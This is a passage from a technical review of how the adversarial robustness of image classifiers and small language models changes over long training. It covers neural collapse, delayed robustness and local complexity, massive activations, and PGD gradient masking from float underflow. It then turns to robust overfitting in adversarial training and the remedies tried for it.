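In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found late gains on harder tasks too. They trained three types of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, for 300 or 350 epochs. The terminal phase starts when training error reaches zero, but because some training labels are wrong, they treated it as starting at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet.

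For each of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, DeepFool was run on 100 test images, and the length of each perturbation was divided by the length of the image. The average ratio rose during training, mostly in the terminal phase. From the start of that phase to the last epoch, the median gain across the 21 networks was 0.0252 and the mean was 0.2452.

The mean gain is almost ten times the median, so a minority of the networks account for nearly all of the total. The 21 gains add up to about 5.15, of which the eleven smallest can contribute at most $11\times0.0252\approx0.28$. The ten largest must therefore average at least 0.49, or about half the norm of the image. The mean gain is larger than the whole distance that the DeepFool paper reports for a small digit classifier, while the median gain is about an eighth of that distance. The median is therefore the better guide to a typical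 network, though up to ten networks may have gained less than 0.0252 or even lost robustness.

The largest gains may be real, since some of the datasets are easy, or they may come from a few images on which DeepFool overshot. With only 100 images per network, a single perturbation with 20 times the norm of its image would add 0.2 to the average.

Clean accuracy changed little over the same period. It rose in 18 of the 21 networks, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points, and the largest fall was from 65.0% to 62.4%, for the DenseNet on ImageNet. During these runs, Papyan and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold at two fixed points (a third and two thirds of the way through for most datasets) and used weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero at every step. Their comparison therefore does not separate the effect of these choices from the effect of training longer.

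They link the gain to what they call neural collapse. Late in training, the last-layer features of all training images in a class contract to a single point, the class mean. The class means spread out until every pair is separated by the same angle, which is as large as possible (about 96° for ten classes). Because the classes are so far apart, noise in the features rarely changes the predicted label. But an attacker changes the pixels, and this arrangement does not limit how far a small pixel change can move the features.

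Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained a VGG and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, well into the terminal phase. They report that PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $8/255$ reduced the accuracy of standard-trained networks to effectively 0%. When the attack targeted a particular wrong class, the features of the altered images landed almost exactly on that class's mean. Simple classifiers built on the features of early layers still labelled many of the altered images correctly, which suggests that the later layers greatly amplify the perturbation.

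The findings of Papyan et al. and Su et al. are compatible because the distance to the decision boundary can grow severalfold in the terminal phase of training and still be within reach of an attacker with a budget of $8/255$.

### Robust accuracy that appears after 10,000 steps

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, reported a much larger effect, which they named delayed robustness. They started from grokking, a phenomenon known mainly from small arithmetic tasks, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on test data only much later. They asked whether networks that become accurate on test data at the usual time might similarly become accurate on adversarial examples only later.

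Their main experiment trained a narrow ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They used neither weight decay nor batch normalization, a common component that rescales each neuron's input to a standard mean and spread across the batch. Throughout training, they attacked test images with ten-step PGD at $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.03 (just under $8/255$) to 0.20. Accuracy under attack began to rise after about $10^4$ training steps and almost equalled clean accuracy by $2\times10^5$ steps.

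How late this is in epochs depends on the batch size, which Humayun and colleagues varied from 64 to 512 in a related test. With batches of 64, $10^4$ steps are 13 epochs and $2\times10^5$ steps are 256 epochs. With batches of 512, they are about 100 and 2,000 epochs.

The same delay appeared in plain convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in a ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It also appeared in a small GPT-style language model that predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text, where the attack altered the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each character inside the model. In the most extreme case, a fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST images in batches of 200, robustness began to rise after roughly $10^4$ steps, or 2,000 passes through the data.

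Robustness did not always rise steadily. When Humayun and colleagues multiplied an MNIST network's initial weights by eight, its robustness peaked repeatedly during training, so the last checkpoint of a long run need not be the most robust.

Larger batches, wider or deeper networks and more training data all made the rise come earlier. Randomly labelled data delayed the reorganisation that Humayun and colleagues associate with the rise. Adding batch normalization to the convolutional network or the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 either removed the rise or delayed it greatly. This makes the "always" in the paper's title hard to defend, since Humayun and colleagues say that almost all modern high-performing networks use batch normalization.

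Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking mostly occurs on small algorithmic datasets or when experimenters greatly inflate the initial weights, and that attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed. But they treat late gains in adversarial robustness separately, and accept that these gains can continue after validation performance has levelled off.

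One reason to doubt the size of the effect in the ResNet18 is that its accuracy under attack came close to its clean accuracy, as happened with the CIFAR-10 model whose apparent robustness Croce and Hein traced to large logits. The PGD attack also could not use the full budgets of 0.16 and 0.20 when starting from the original image. Each of its ten steps changed a pixel by at most 0.0156, for a total of at most 0.156.

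### How to count the bends near an image

Humayun and colleagues use the geometry of ReLU networks to explain delayed robustness. The output of such a network bends wherever the input to one of its neurons crosses zero. These bends divide the space of images into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the pixels. Local complexity is the number of bends close to a given image.

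The calculation works as follows:

1. Choose $P$ random directions $v_1,\dots,v_P$ at right angles to each other, each of length 1.
2. Build the $2P$ points $x\pm r\,v_p$ around the image $x$. Most of the experiments used $P=25$ and $r=0.005$.
3. Pass all the points through the network.
4. In each layer, count the neurons whose input is positive for some of the points and negative for others.
5. Add up the counts over the layers.

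A first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ has the value $w^\top x+b$ at the image and $w^\top x+b\pm r\,w^\top v_p$ at the surrounding points. It therefore counts when

$$|w^\top x+b|<r\max_p|w^\top v_p| .$$

In later layers the count is approximate, because the earlier layers have already distorted the arrangement of the points.

Averaged over many images, local complexity usually fell, rose until the network fitted its training data, then fell again. Humayun and colleagues call the second fall region migration, because the bends move away from the data and gather near the boundary between classes. They confirmed the movement in small networks with SplineCam, a program that computes the regions exactly on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. In one MNIST network late in training, two slices near the class boundary contained about 123,000 and 88,000 regions, while two slices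 of equal area further away contained about 33,000 and 32,000. The second fall always started before robustness rose.

The effects of batch normalization fit this account. Humayun and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that batch normalization places the bends as close to the training data as possible. In their convolutional network, local complexity stayed higher with batch normalization than without it. In a ResNet18 with batch normalization, trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity rose throughout training.

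But fewer bends near an image do not imply a larger input margin, because the margin within a linear region depends on both the logit gap and the gradient of that gap. If the gap is small and the gradient is steep, a small perturbation can change the label without moving the image out of its region.

Local complexity also covers a much smaller neighbourhood than the attacks do. In the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given $w$, so with 25 directions and a radius of 0.005, the formula above counts a first-layer bend only if it lies within roughly 0.0002 of the image. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.03 can move the image thousands of times as far. Humayun and colleagues saw similar trends with larger radii, but a count at such a small scale can only be an indirect sign of robustness. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical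 explanation for why local complexity rises and falls, or why the bends migrate so late.

### Massive activations

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe a possible cause of the migration in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. Massive activations are a handful of values inside a network that grow far larger than the rest. Earlier work had found them in large language models. Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image classifiers, including a ResNet18 where the values reached about 15,000.

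Their argument starts from the distance between a layer's input $x$ and the point where one of its neurons bends, which is $|w^\top x+b|/\|w\|$. Suppose that entry $k$ of $x$ is massive, so that all the other entries together have length less than $\eta|x_k|$ for some $\eta<1$. Write $w_{-k}$ for the weights without entry $k$. Then

$$|w^\top x+b|\;\ge\;|x_k|\big(|w_k|-\eta\|w_{-k}\|\big)-|b| .$$

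If the bracket is positive, a large enough $x_k$ moves the input arbitrarily far from the bend. A second theorem extends this to whole networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so carry the massive value forward.

The bracket must be positive for every neuron in every layer, which is a strong condition. With random weights, a layer input of 200 entries and $\eta=0.01$, about one neuron in nine would violate it. The theorem also does not cover attention or normalization layers, and its conclusion is about bends, not class boundaries.

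Fahradyan and colleagues then tracked the largest activations, local complexity and robust accuracy during training. In image classifiers and in a small language model, massive activations grew while local complexity fell and robustness rose. To test for a causal link, they set the largest activations to zero in trained networks and compared the result with zeroing the same number of random ones. They measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether right or wrong:

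| Network | Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | none | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
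| | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

ViT Tiny is a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, and Pythia 160M is a language model with 160 million weights. In all three networks, removing the largest activations brought bends back towards the data and made predictions much easier to change. This is good evidence that massive activations keep local complexity low.

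The evidence that massive activations cause robustness is weaker, because zeroing them also damages the network. Earlier research, which Fahradyan and colleagues cite, found that these activations act as fixed biases that the rest of the network depends on. Without them, a network makes more mistakes and probably has smaller logit gaps, and either could make its predictions less stable. Zeroing random activations doesn't control for this, because it barely affects accuracy. A better control would be a different change to the network that lowers clean accuracy by the same amount.

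Massive activations can't fully explain delayed robustness. In an MNIST network without residual connections, they appeared in the first layer and faded in later layers. Yet Humayun and colleagues found delayed robustness in plain convolutional and fully connected networks.

### When a large logit gap disables PGD

The main objection to delayed robustness is gradient masking: growing logits may weaken PGD while the network stays just as fragile. With two classes, true class $y$, rival $j$ and logit gap $g=f_y-f_j$, the gradient that PGD follows is

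$$\nabla_xL=p_j\,\nabla_xf_j-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_xf_y,\qquad p_j=1-p_y=\frac{e^{-g}}{1+e^{-g}} .$$

$\ell_\infty$ PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient would not matter in exact arithmetic. But most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, which stores about seven significant digits, and the two terms fail at different points.

The computer calculates $p_y$ as $1/(1+e^{-g})$. The next 32-bit number above 1 is $1+2^{-23}$, so the denominator rounds to exactly 1 once $e^{-g}$ falls to $2^{-24}$, at a gap of $24\ln2\approx16.6$. From there on, the computed $1-p_y$ is zero, and the loss no longer gives PGD a gradient for lowering the true class's score. The rival's term stays above zero up to a much larger gap, because 32-bit numbers are spaced far more closely near zero than near 1. The smallest positive one is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so $e^{-g}$ rounds to zero at a gap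 of about 104, or about 87 on hardware that replaces the very smallest numbers with zero.

| Logit gap | $e^{-g}$ | Computed $1-p_y$ | Computed $p_j$ | Effect on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | works normally |
| 20 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | 0 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | raises the rival's score only |
| 110 | $1.7\times10^{-48}$ | 0 | 0 | does not move |

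At a gap of 20, PGD can waste its budget on changes that raise both scores equally. At a gap of 110, the gradient is exactly zero, so PGD returns its starting point and the network appears robust on that image at every budget.

Long training can produce gaps of this size. In Lyu and Li's MNIST run, a training loss of $10^{-120}$ implies a logit gap of at least 265 on every training image. They had to modify their loss calculation to keep training at such small losses. This problem does not affect their robustness results, because the Carlini–Wagner attack uses logit differences rather than the cross-entropy loss.

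Gaps above 16.6 are also plausible in the ResNet18 of Humayun and colleagues, because nothing in its training, such as weight decay, restrained the scores. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so its steps stay large even when the gradients are tiny. In Adam's usual form, this compensation weakens only when gradients approach $10^{-8}$, the value of $e^{-g}$ at a gap of about 18. This estimate is rough because the gradient for a weight also depends on the rest of the network. Plotting the logit gaps on test images alongside the PGD curve would show whether the gaps grew large enough to matter.

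The same rounding can affect training. In ordinary 32-bit training, an example with a gap above 104 no longer contributes to the weight updates. According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, research on grokking led Prieto and colleagues (2025) to identify numerical instabilities in the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, and to develop a more stable alternative.

### How far AutoAttack answers the objection

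Only one of AutoAttack's four attacks uses the cross-entropy loss, so underflow in that loss cannot explain a rise in robust accuracy against all four.

Fahradyan and colleagues did find a late rise under AutoAttack, and they work independently of the group that first reported delayed robustness. They present AutoAttack as an improvement on earlier work that used only PGD. In fact an appendix by Humayun and colleagues already contains an AutoAttack curve, which rises during delayed generalization. The newer experiments cover more networks, but at very small budgets:

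| Network and data | Budget |
|---|---|
| Fully connected network with residual connections, MNIST | 0.03 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 |
| ViT Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 |
| ViT Small, Imagenette | 0.0025 |
| GPT, Shakespeare | 0.01 (embeddings) |
| Pythia 160M, a large text collection | 0.001 (embeddings) |

For the photographs, a budget of 0.0025 is less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. It is a twelfth of the smallest budget in the PGD experiments on the ResNet18, so the AutoAttack result does not confirm that a standard-trained network can keep nearly all of its clean accuracy at 0.03. Even at these small budgets, the attack changed about 60% of ViT Tiny's predictions and 93% of Pythia's.

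The attacks were also weaker than usual. The gradient-based attacks used 10 steps with 5 restarts, and Square Attack used 2,000 queries, whereas Croce and Hein's standard version uses 100 steps and 5,000 queries. Fahradyan and colleagues ran Square Attack only on images, so they had no gradient-free check on the language-model results.

The MNIST network provides the most convincing evidence of a real late gain. Following Humayun and colleagues, Fahradyan and colleagues trained it with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Squared error pulls the scores towards fixed targets and so doesn't push the logit gap to grow without limit. Underflow is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, even under the cross-entropy part of the attack. However, the attack budget of 0.03 is only a tenth of what researchers commonly use on MNIST.

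The language-model results are less clear evidence that robustness rises late. In Pythia models of several sizes, robustness to changes in the embeddings rose as massive activations grew, but this happened relatively early in training, not long after accuracy had levelled off. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the very large training set makes the rise happen earlier, as larger training sets did on MNIST. These tests also do not measure resistance to harmful prompts, because an attacker who can only choose words cannot make arbitrary small changes to embeddings.

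### Reconciling late gains with shrinking margins

The experiments with shrinking margins differ from these in several ways at once. Some of the differences have a direct test behind them, while others are only plausible explanations:

| Difference | Where robustness fell or stayed flat | Where it rose late | Tested or conjecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of training | Mickisch and colleagues: steepest fall in the early epochs of a 40-epoch run | Lyu and Li: epochs 38 to 10,000; Papyan and colleagues: mostly after zero training error | Late gains measured within single runs; an early fall followed by a late recovery is conjecture |
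| Batch normalization | Su and colleagues: standard networks, which normally include it, at effectively 0% | Humayun and colleagues: none; Papyan and colleagues: present | Tested on CIFAR-10: adding it removed or greatly delayed the rise under PGD |
| Budget | $8/255$ for Su and colleagues; average distances for Mickisch and colleagues | 0.001 to 0.03 under AutoAttack; 0.03 to 0.20 under PGD | Partly tested: the size of the gain depended on the budget on MNIST |
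| Attack | DeepFool; seven-step PGD for Wang and Horne | Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, ten-step PGD, shortened AutoAttack | Tested at small budgets; that underflow inflated the large PGD gains is conjecture |
| Dataset | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | The same three and others | Training-set size tested on MNIST; the choice of dataset alone cannot explain the conflict |
| Misclassified images | In the average for Mickisch and colleagues; left out by Wang and Horne | Failures in robust accuracy; in the average for Papyan and colleagues | Conjecture |

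Batch normalization explains part of the conflict. Papyan and colleagues used it in their VGG networks in place of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and the standard ResNet and DenseNet designs already include it. So it does not stop DeepFool distances from growing late in training. In the experiments of Humayun and colleagues, it removed the rise in PGD accuracy at budgets of 0.03 and above. The two results are compatible if the distances grow but stay well below those budgets. Another conjecture is that batch normalization also kept the logits smaller and so prevented PGD from failing.

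How a study treats misclassified images can make average distance and robust accuracy diverge, but it can't explain why Mickisch and colleagues disagree with Papyan and colleagues, because both groups averaged DeepFool distances over correctly and incorrectly classified images.

That disagreement is the hardest to resolve because both groups also used Fashion-MNIST. The average distance on it declined after the first epoch for Mickisch and colleagues but grew with training for Papyan and colleagues. The phase of training may account for some of this. Papyan and colleagues saved their networks only at certain epochs and could have missed a peak in the first one, and a run of 350 epochs leaves much more time for the distance to recover. But on MNIST, the average distance for Mickisch and colleagues' dense network kept falling after the training error was almost zero, when it should have begun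 to rise.

The training recipes may matter more than the phase of training. Weight decay and the two cuts in the learning rate could each have made the networks of Papyan and colleagues less sensitive to changes in their inputs late in the run. To test this, one could train the same Fashion-MNIST network for 350 epochs with and without each of them, and run DeepFool and AutoAttack at every epoch on a fixed set of images that the network classifies correctly throughout.

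## Adversarial training beyond its best epoch

When a network is adversarially trained on only the original training images, its robust accuracy on test images rises at first and then falls, while its robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting. The evidence for this fall is firmer than for either trend in standard training, because it appears under strong attacks at the usual budgets and in several independent experiments. Clean accuracy may rise or fall over the same epochs. With enough extra training images, the fall disappears and networks can keep improving for thousands of epochs.

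### The fall after the first learning-rate cut

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a 28-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using a ten-step PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $8/255$, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy) fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end. Clean error was 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint and 13.4% at the end. Training past the most robust checkpoint therefore raised clean accuracy by half a point but lowered robust accuracy by eight points, so selecting a checkpoint by clean accuracy alone would have favoured a less robust model.

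Rice and colleagues found the same rise in robust error on every dataset they tried, but clean error did not always move the same way:

| Dataset and attack | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error at the robust best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| SVHN, $\ell_2$ | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
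| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 63.0% | 94.8% | 40.1% | 63.2% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean error fell slightly in five of six cases. On ImageNet, clean and robust error both rose much higher, so an earlier checkpoint was better on both measures.

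The ImageNet figures need more caution than the others. Rice and colleagues continued training published robust models at a low learning rate instead of training networks from scratch. The robust error of the $\ell_\infty$ model, which had a budget of $4/255$, fell from 66.4% to 62.7% before it rose. The errors also fluctuated widely. Over the last five epochs, that model's clean error had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The paper gives the budget for the $\ell_2$ attack as $76/255$, $128/255$ and 3 in different places, so the $\ell_2$ results are hard to compare with others.

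When the best epoch occurs depends heavily on the learning rate. In a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10, moving the first learning-rate cut from epoch 100 to epoch 60 raised the lowest robust error only from 46.7% to 47.4%. Schedules that lowered the rate gradually produced smoother curves, but robust error still rose late in training, and their best checkpoints were worse than with a single sharp cut. Overfitting can also begin without a cut. On SVHN, where training started at a tenth of the usual rate, robust error under the $\ell_2$ attack was already rising after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues suggest that overfitting begins once the learning rate falls below some threshold.

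A short run with the right schedule can end at its best point. With a one-step attack, which takes less compute, and a learning rate that rises and falls once, a 50-epoch run ended with a robust error of 53.2%, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (53.7%). Running the same schedule for too many epochs brought the overfitting back.

Making the network larger does not prevent this loss of robustness either. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their ResNet, the lowest robust error fell from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final one from 51.4% to 48.8%. The wider network's robust error still rose by seven points after its best epoch.

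### Early stopping compared with newer methods

Part of the apparent progress in adversarial training came from stopping training at a better time. TRADES, a method from 2019, trains on clean images and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on a clean image and on its attacked version. Its inventors reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which seemed a large improvement on plain PGD training. But their public code stops training after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES for 200 epochs, its robust error ended at 50.6%. When they used an early checkpoint from plain PGD training, the robust error was 42.3% with the same architecture and 20-step attack.

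They chose that checkpoint by its test error, which makes the result look better than it should. In a similar run, choosing by held-out images instead made the result only 0.2 points worse.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, disagree that the two methods are equally good. They stopped both early, using a separate validation set, and tested them with a stronger combination of attacks. TRADES reached a robust accuracy of 51.9%, against an average of 50.8% over ten runs of plain PGD training, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 82.7% against 84.8%. The stronger attacks could explain the disagreement. Plain PGD training had a robust accuracy of 57.7% under the 20-step attack that Rice and colleagues used, so the stronger attacks would probably have succeeded on many images where that attack failed,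 which could easily reverse a one-point difference between the methods. The one-point advantage of TRADES is small compared with the eight points that plain PGD training loses when it runs too long.

The best epoch can also differ between implementations. Gowal and colleagues cut the learning rate at the same two points of a 200-epoch run, but their validation accuracy peaked about 75 minutes into the 90-minute run, which would be near epoch 167, well after the second cut.

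Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the smaller ResNet, where early stopping gave a robust error of 46.9%. After a full run, the error was 48.8% with cutout (which masks a square of each training image), 49.1% with mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels), and 53.0% with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The best checkpoints from the cutout and mixup runs had errors of 46.7% and 46.3%, hardly better than early stopping alone.

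Only extra data helped substantially. With 500,000 additional images, labelled by a standard classifier, the best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%. But robust error fluctuated by almost ten points late in that run and averaged 47.1% at the end, so the best figure may be partly due to chance variation between epochs.

### Memorised and mislabelled images

A network that keeps improving on its training images while getting worse on new ones must be learning details that do not carry over. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to a particular group of training images. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each. They then recorded which training images each network misclassified at its most robust epoch, before overfitting.

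None of the ResNet-18s robustly learned 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. The number was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network, and 1,559 for the largest wide ResNet. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so the images are not simply corrupt. Lee and Chung call them robustly unlearnable for a given architecture and argue that they drive robust overfitting.

The argument uses a model with two classes. Let $f$ be the network's score in favour of the correct label on an attacked training image. The network then gives that label a probability of $\sigma(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$. If the training target gives it a probability of $q$, the gradient of the loss is

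$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}=\sigma(f)-q .$$

In ordinary adversarial training, $q=1$. On images the network has learned well, $\sigma(f)$ is close to 1 and the gradient almost vanishes. On an unlearnable image, $f$ stays near zero, so the gradient stays near $-\tfrac12$ and training keeps pushing $f$ up. The network cannot represent the image's robust feature, so $f$ can rise only if the weights fit random details of that image. Lee and Chung prove that, with confident targets, these memorised details eventually outweigh the robust feature that the network uses on new images.

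We can test this by changing the targets. If $q=\tfrac12$ on an unlearnable image, the gradient at $f=0$ is zero, so training does not push the network to memorise the image. Such targets can come from distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output probabilities of an already trained teacher. Lee and Chung first used earlier versions of a network as its teacher. A teacher from the most robust epoch reduced the student's overfitting, but one from the end of training, which had already overfitted, increased it.

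The theory covers far fewer unlearnable images than the experiments found. Its limit is on the order of $\log d$ images in $d$ dimensions, and $\log d$ is about 8 for a CIFAR-10 image. The number of unlearnable images alone also can't predict the size of the fall. Larger networks have fewer of them, yet doubling the width of the ResNet that Rice and colleagues used reduced the fall only from 8.2 to 7.0 points. A larger network may also memorise the remaining ones more easily.

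A related explanation is that adversarial training produces wrong labels even when the original labels are right. Suppose an attack moves a picture of a cat towards the class "dog". The altered picture may be ambiguous, but the model is still trained to label it "cat" with complete confidence. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) cite Dong, Liu and Shang (2022), who interpret robust overfitting as a result of label noise. Wei, Guo and Wang also cite an experiment in which softer labels from distillation raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%.

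This gain is consistent with the label-noise explanation, but softer labels would also reduce memorisation of unlearnable images. Overfitting can also occur without wrong labels. In simulations by Donhauser and colleagues, early stopping helped an adversarially trained linear classifier even though every label was correct and the attack could not change the true class.

### Sharp minima and weight averaging

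Another explanation is that late adversarial training may move the weights into a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. The loss on test images is a slightly different function of the weights from the loss on training images, so weights at the bottom of a sharp training minimum may have a high test loss. Robust accuracy could then fall on test images while it rises on training images.

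Researchers have tested this idea with training methods that favour flat minima, such as perturbing the weights as well as the images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists one such model with a robust accuracy of 56.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.4% for the larger network of Rice and colleagues. Both were trained for 200 epochs without extra data. Flatness may help, but this comparison does not show that sharp minima cause the late decline, because a method can improve the best checkpoint and leave the fall after it unchanged.

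Weight averaging gives a more useful test because it is simple to add to an existing run. Alongside the current weights $\theta_t$, the training program keeps a running average,

$$\bar\theta_t=\tau\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\tau)\,\theta_t ,$$

and uses $\bar\theta$ as the final network. Gowal and colleagues found that this consistently improved robust accuracy. Without extra data, it helped about as much as switching from plain PGD training to TRADES, which was worth roughly one point.

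But averaging did not prevent robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues used it with $\tau=0.995$ in all their experiments, and without extra data the robust accuracy of a wide ResNet still fell by almost ten points under AutoAttack. If they updated the average after every training step, it covered roughly the last 200 steps, or about eight epochs at the large batch size in that run. The decline lasted about 300 epochs. An average over such a short window can smooth out fluctuations, but it follows any slow drift in the weights.

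### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues argue that late adversarial training makes a network discard useful features because more than one class has them. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. Early in training, the network can lower its high loss by learning any helpful feature. Later, it can reduce the remaining loss by relying on features that belong to a single class, such as the shape of a car's roof. This makes it more confident on the training images but leaves it with fewer features to use when an attack disturbs a new image.

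To measure this, Wei and colleagues looked at the last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of features. The contribution of feature $j$ to the score of class $i$ is $g_j(x)W_{ij}$, where $g_j(x)$ is the value of the feature and $W_{ij}$ its weight. Collecting these contributions for attacked test images of class $i$ and averaging them gives a vector $A_i$. The total similarity between classes is then

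$$\text{CAS}=\sum_{i\ne j}\max\left(\frac{A_i^\top A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|},\,0\right).$$

A high value means that the network uses many of the same features for different classes. With ten classes, the maximum is 90.

For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, this similarity rose and fell together with robust accuracy:

| Training budget | Measure | Epoch 10 | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
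| $8/255$ | Similarity | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| | Robust accuracy | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| $12/255$ | Similarity | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| | Robust accuracy | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| $16/255$ | Similarity | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |
| | Robust accuracy | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

The fall in robust accuracy after the best epoch depends on the perturbation budget used in training. At $2/255$, Wei and colleagues found little robust overfitting and no significant difference in shared features between the best and last checkpoints. Both grew as the budget increased to $8/255$, then shrank at $12/255$ and $16/255$. Wei and colleagues suggest that very strong attacks prevent the network from learning many shared features, so it has fewer to lose later in training.

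They support the explanation with a simplified model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature that is present has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the attacker can change every feature by up to $\epsilon$. A linear classifier gives weight $w_1$ to the classes' own features and $w_2$ to the shared ones. Apart from a penalty on large weights, its average loss under attack works out as

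$$-\,w_1(\mu-2\epsilon)\;-\;w_2\Big(\mu-\frac{s}{\sqrt\pi}-2\epsilon\Big).$$

The term $s/\sqrt\pi$ puts the shared features at a disadvantage. Each separates the correct class from only one rival, so the attacker can choose the rival whose separating feature is weaker on that input. Training therefore sets $w_2$ to zero once $\epsilon$ exceeds $\tfrac12(\mu-s/\sqrt\pi)$, but keeps using the classes' own features until $\epsilon$ reaches $\mu/2$. Wei and colleagues prove that dropping the shared features lowers robust accuracy, which rises with $w_2$ as long as $w_2$ is no larger than $w_1$.

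The model explains why training with a robust loss can give shared features too little weight, but not why a network would learn them and then discard them. Because the loss is linear in the weights, gradient descent from zero either raises $w_2$ steadily to its final value or never raises it. The only evidence for forgetting comes from measurements on real networks, where shared features and robust accuracy decline together. This does not establish that one causes the other. Distillation kept the similarity high and also reduced robust overfitting, but as with the other explanations, softer labels could have helped for a different reason.

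### Extra images move the best epoch to the end

The explanations based on memorisation predict that overfitting should weaken when a network sees each image less often. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of extra data by adding artificial images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures. The model had learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so it added new variations but no new photographs. An epoch always meant 50,000 images, however many artificial ones were available, so the compute for a run grew only with the number of epochs.

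The results for a wide ResNet trained with TRADES were:

| Artificial images | Length of run (epochs) | Best epoch | Clean accuracy, best to last | AutoAttack accuracy, best to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 400 | 86 | 84.4% to 82.2% | 54.6% to 44.9% |
| none | 800 | 88 | 83.6% to 82.2% | 53.1% to 44.6% |
| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 91.3% to 91.5% | 63.7% to 63.8% |
| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 92.1% to 92.1% | 65.7% to 65.6% |
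| 20 million | 1,600 | 1,593 | 92.5% to 92.6% | 67.1% to 67.1% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 92.6% to 92.5% | 67.3% to 67.3% |

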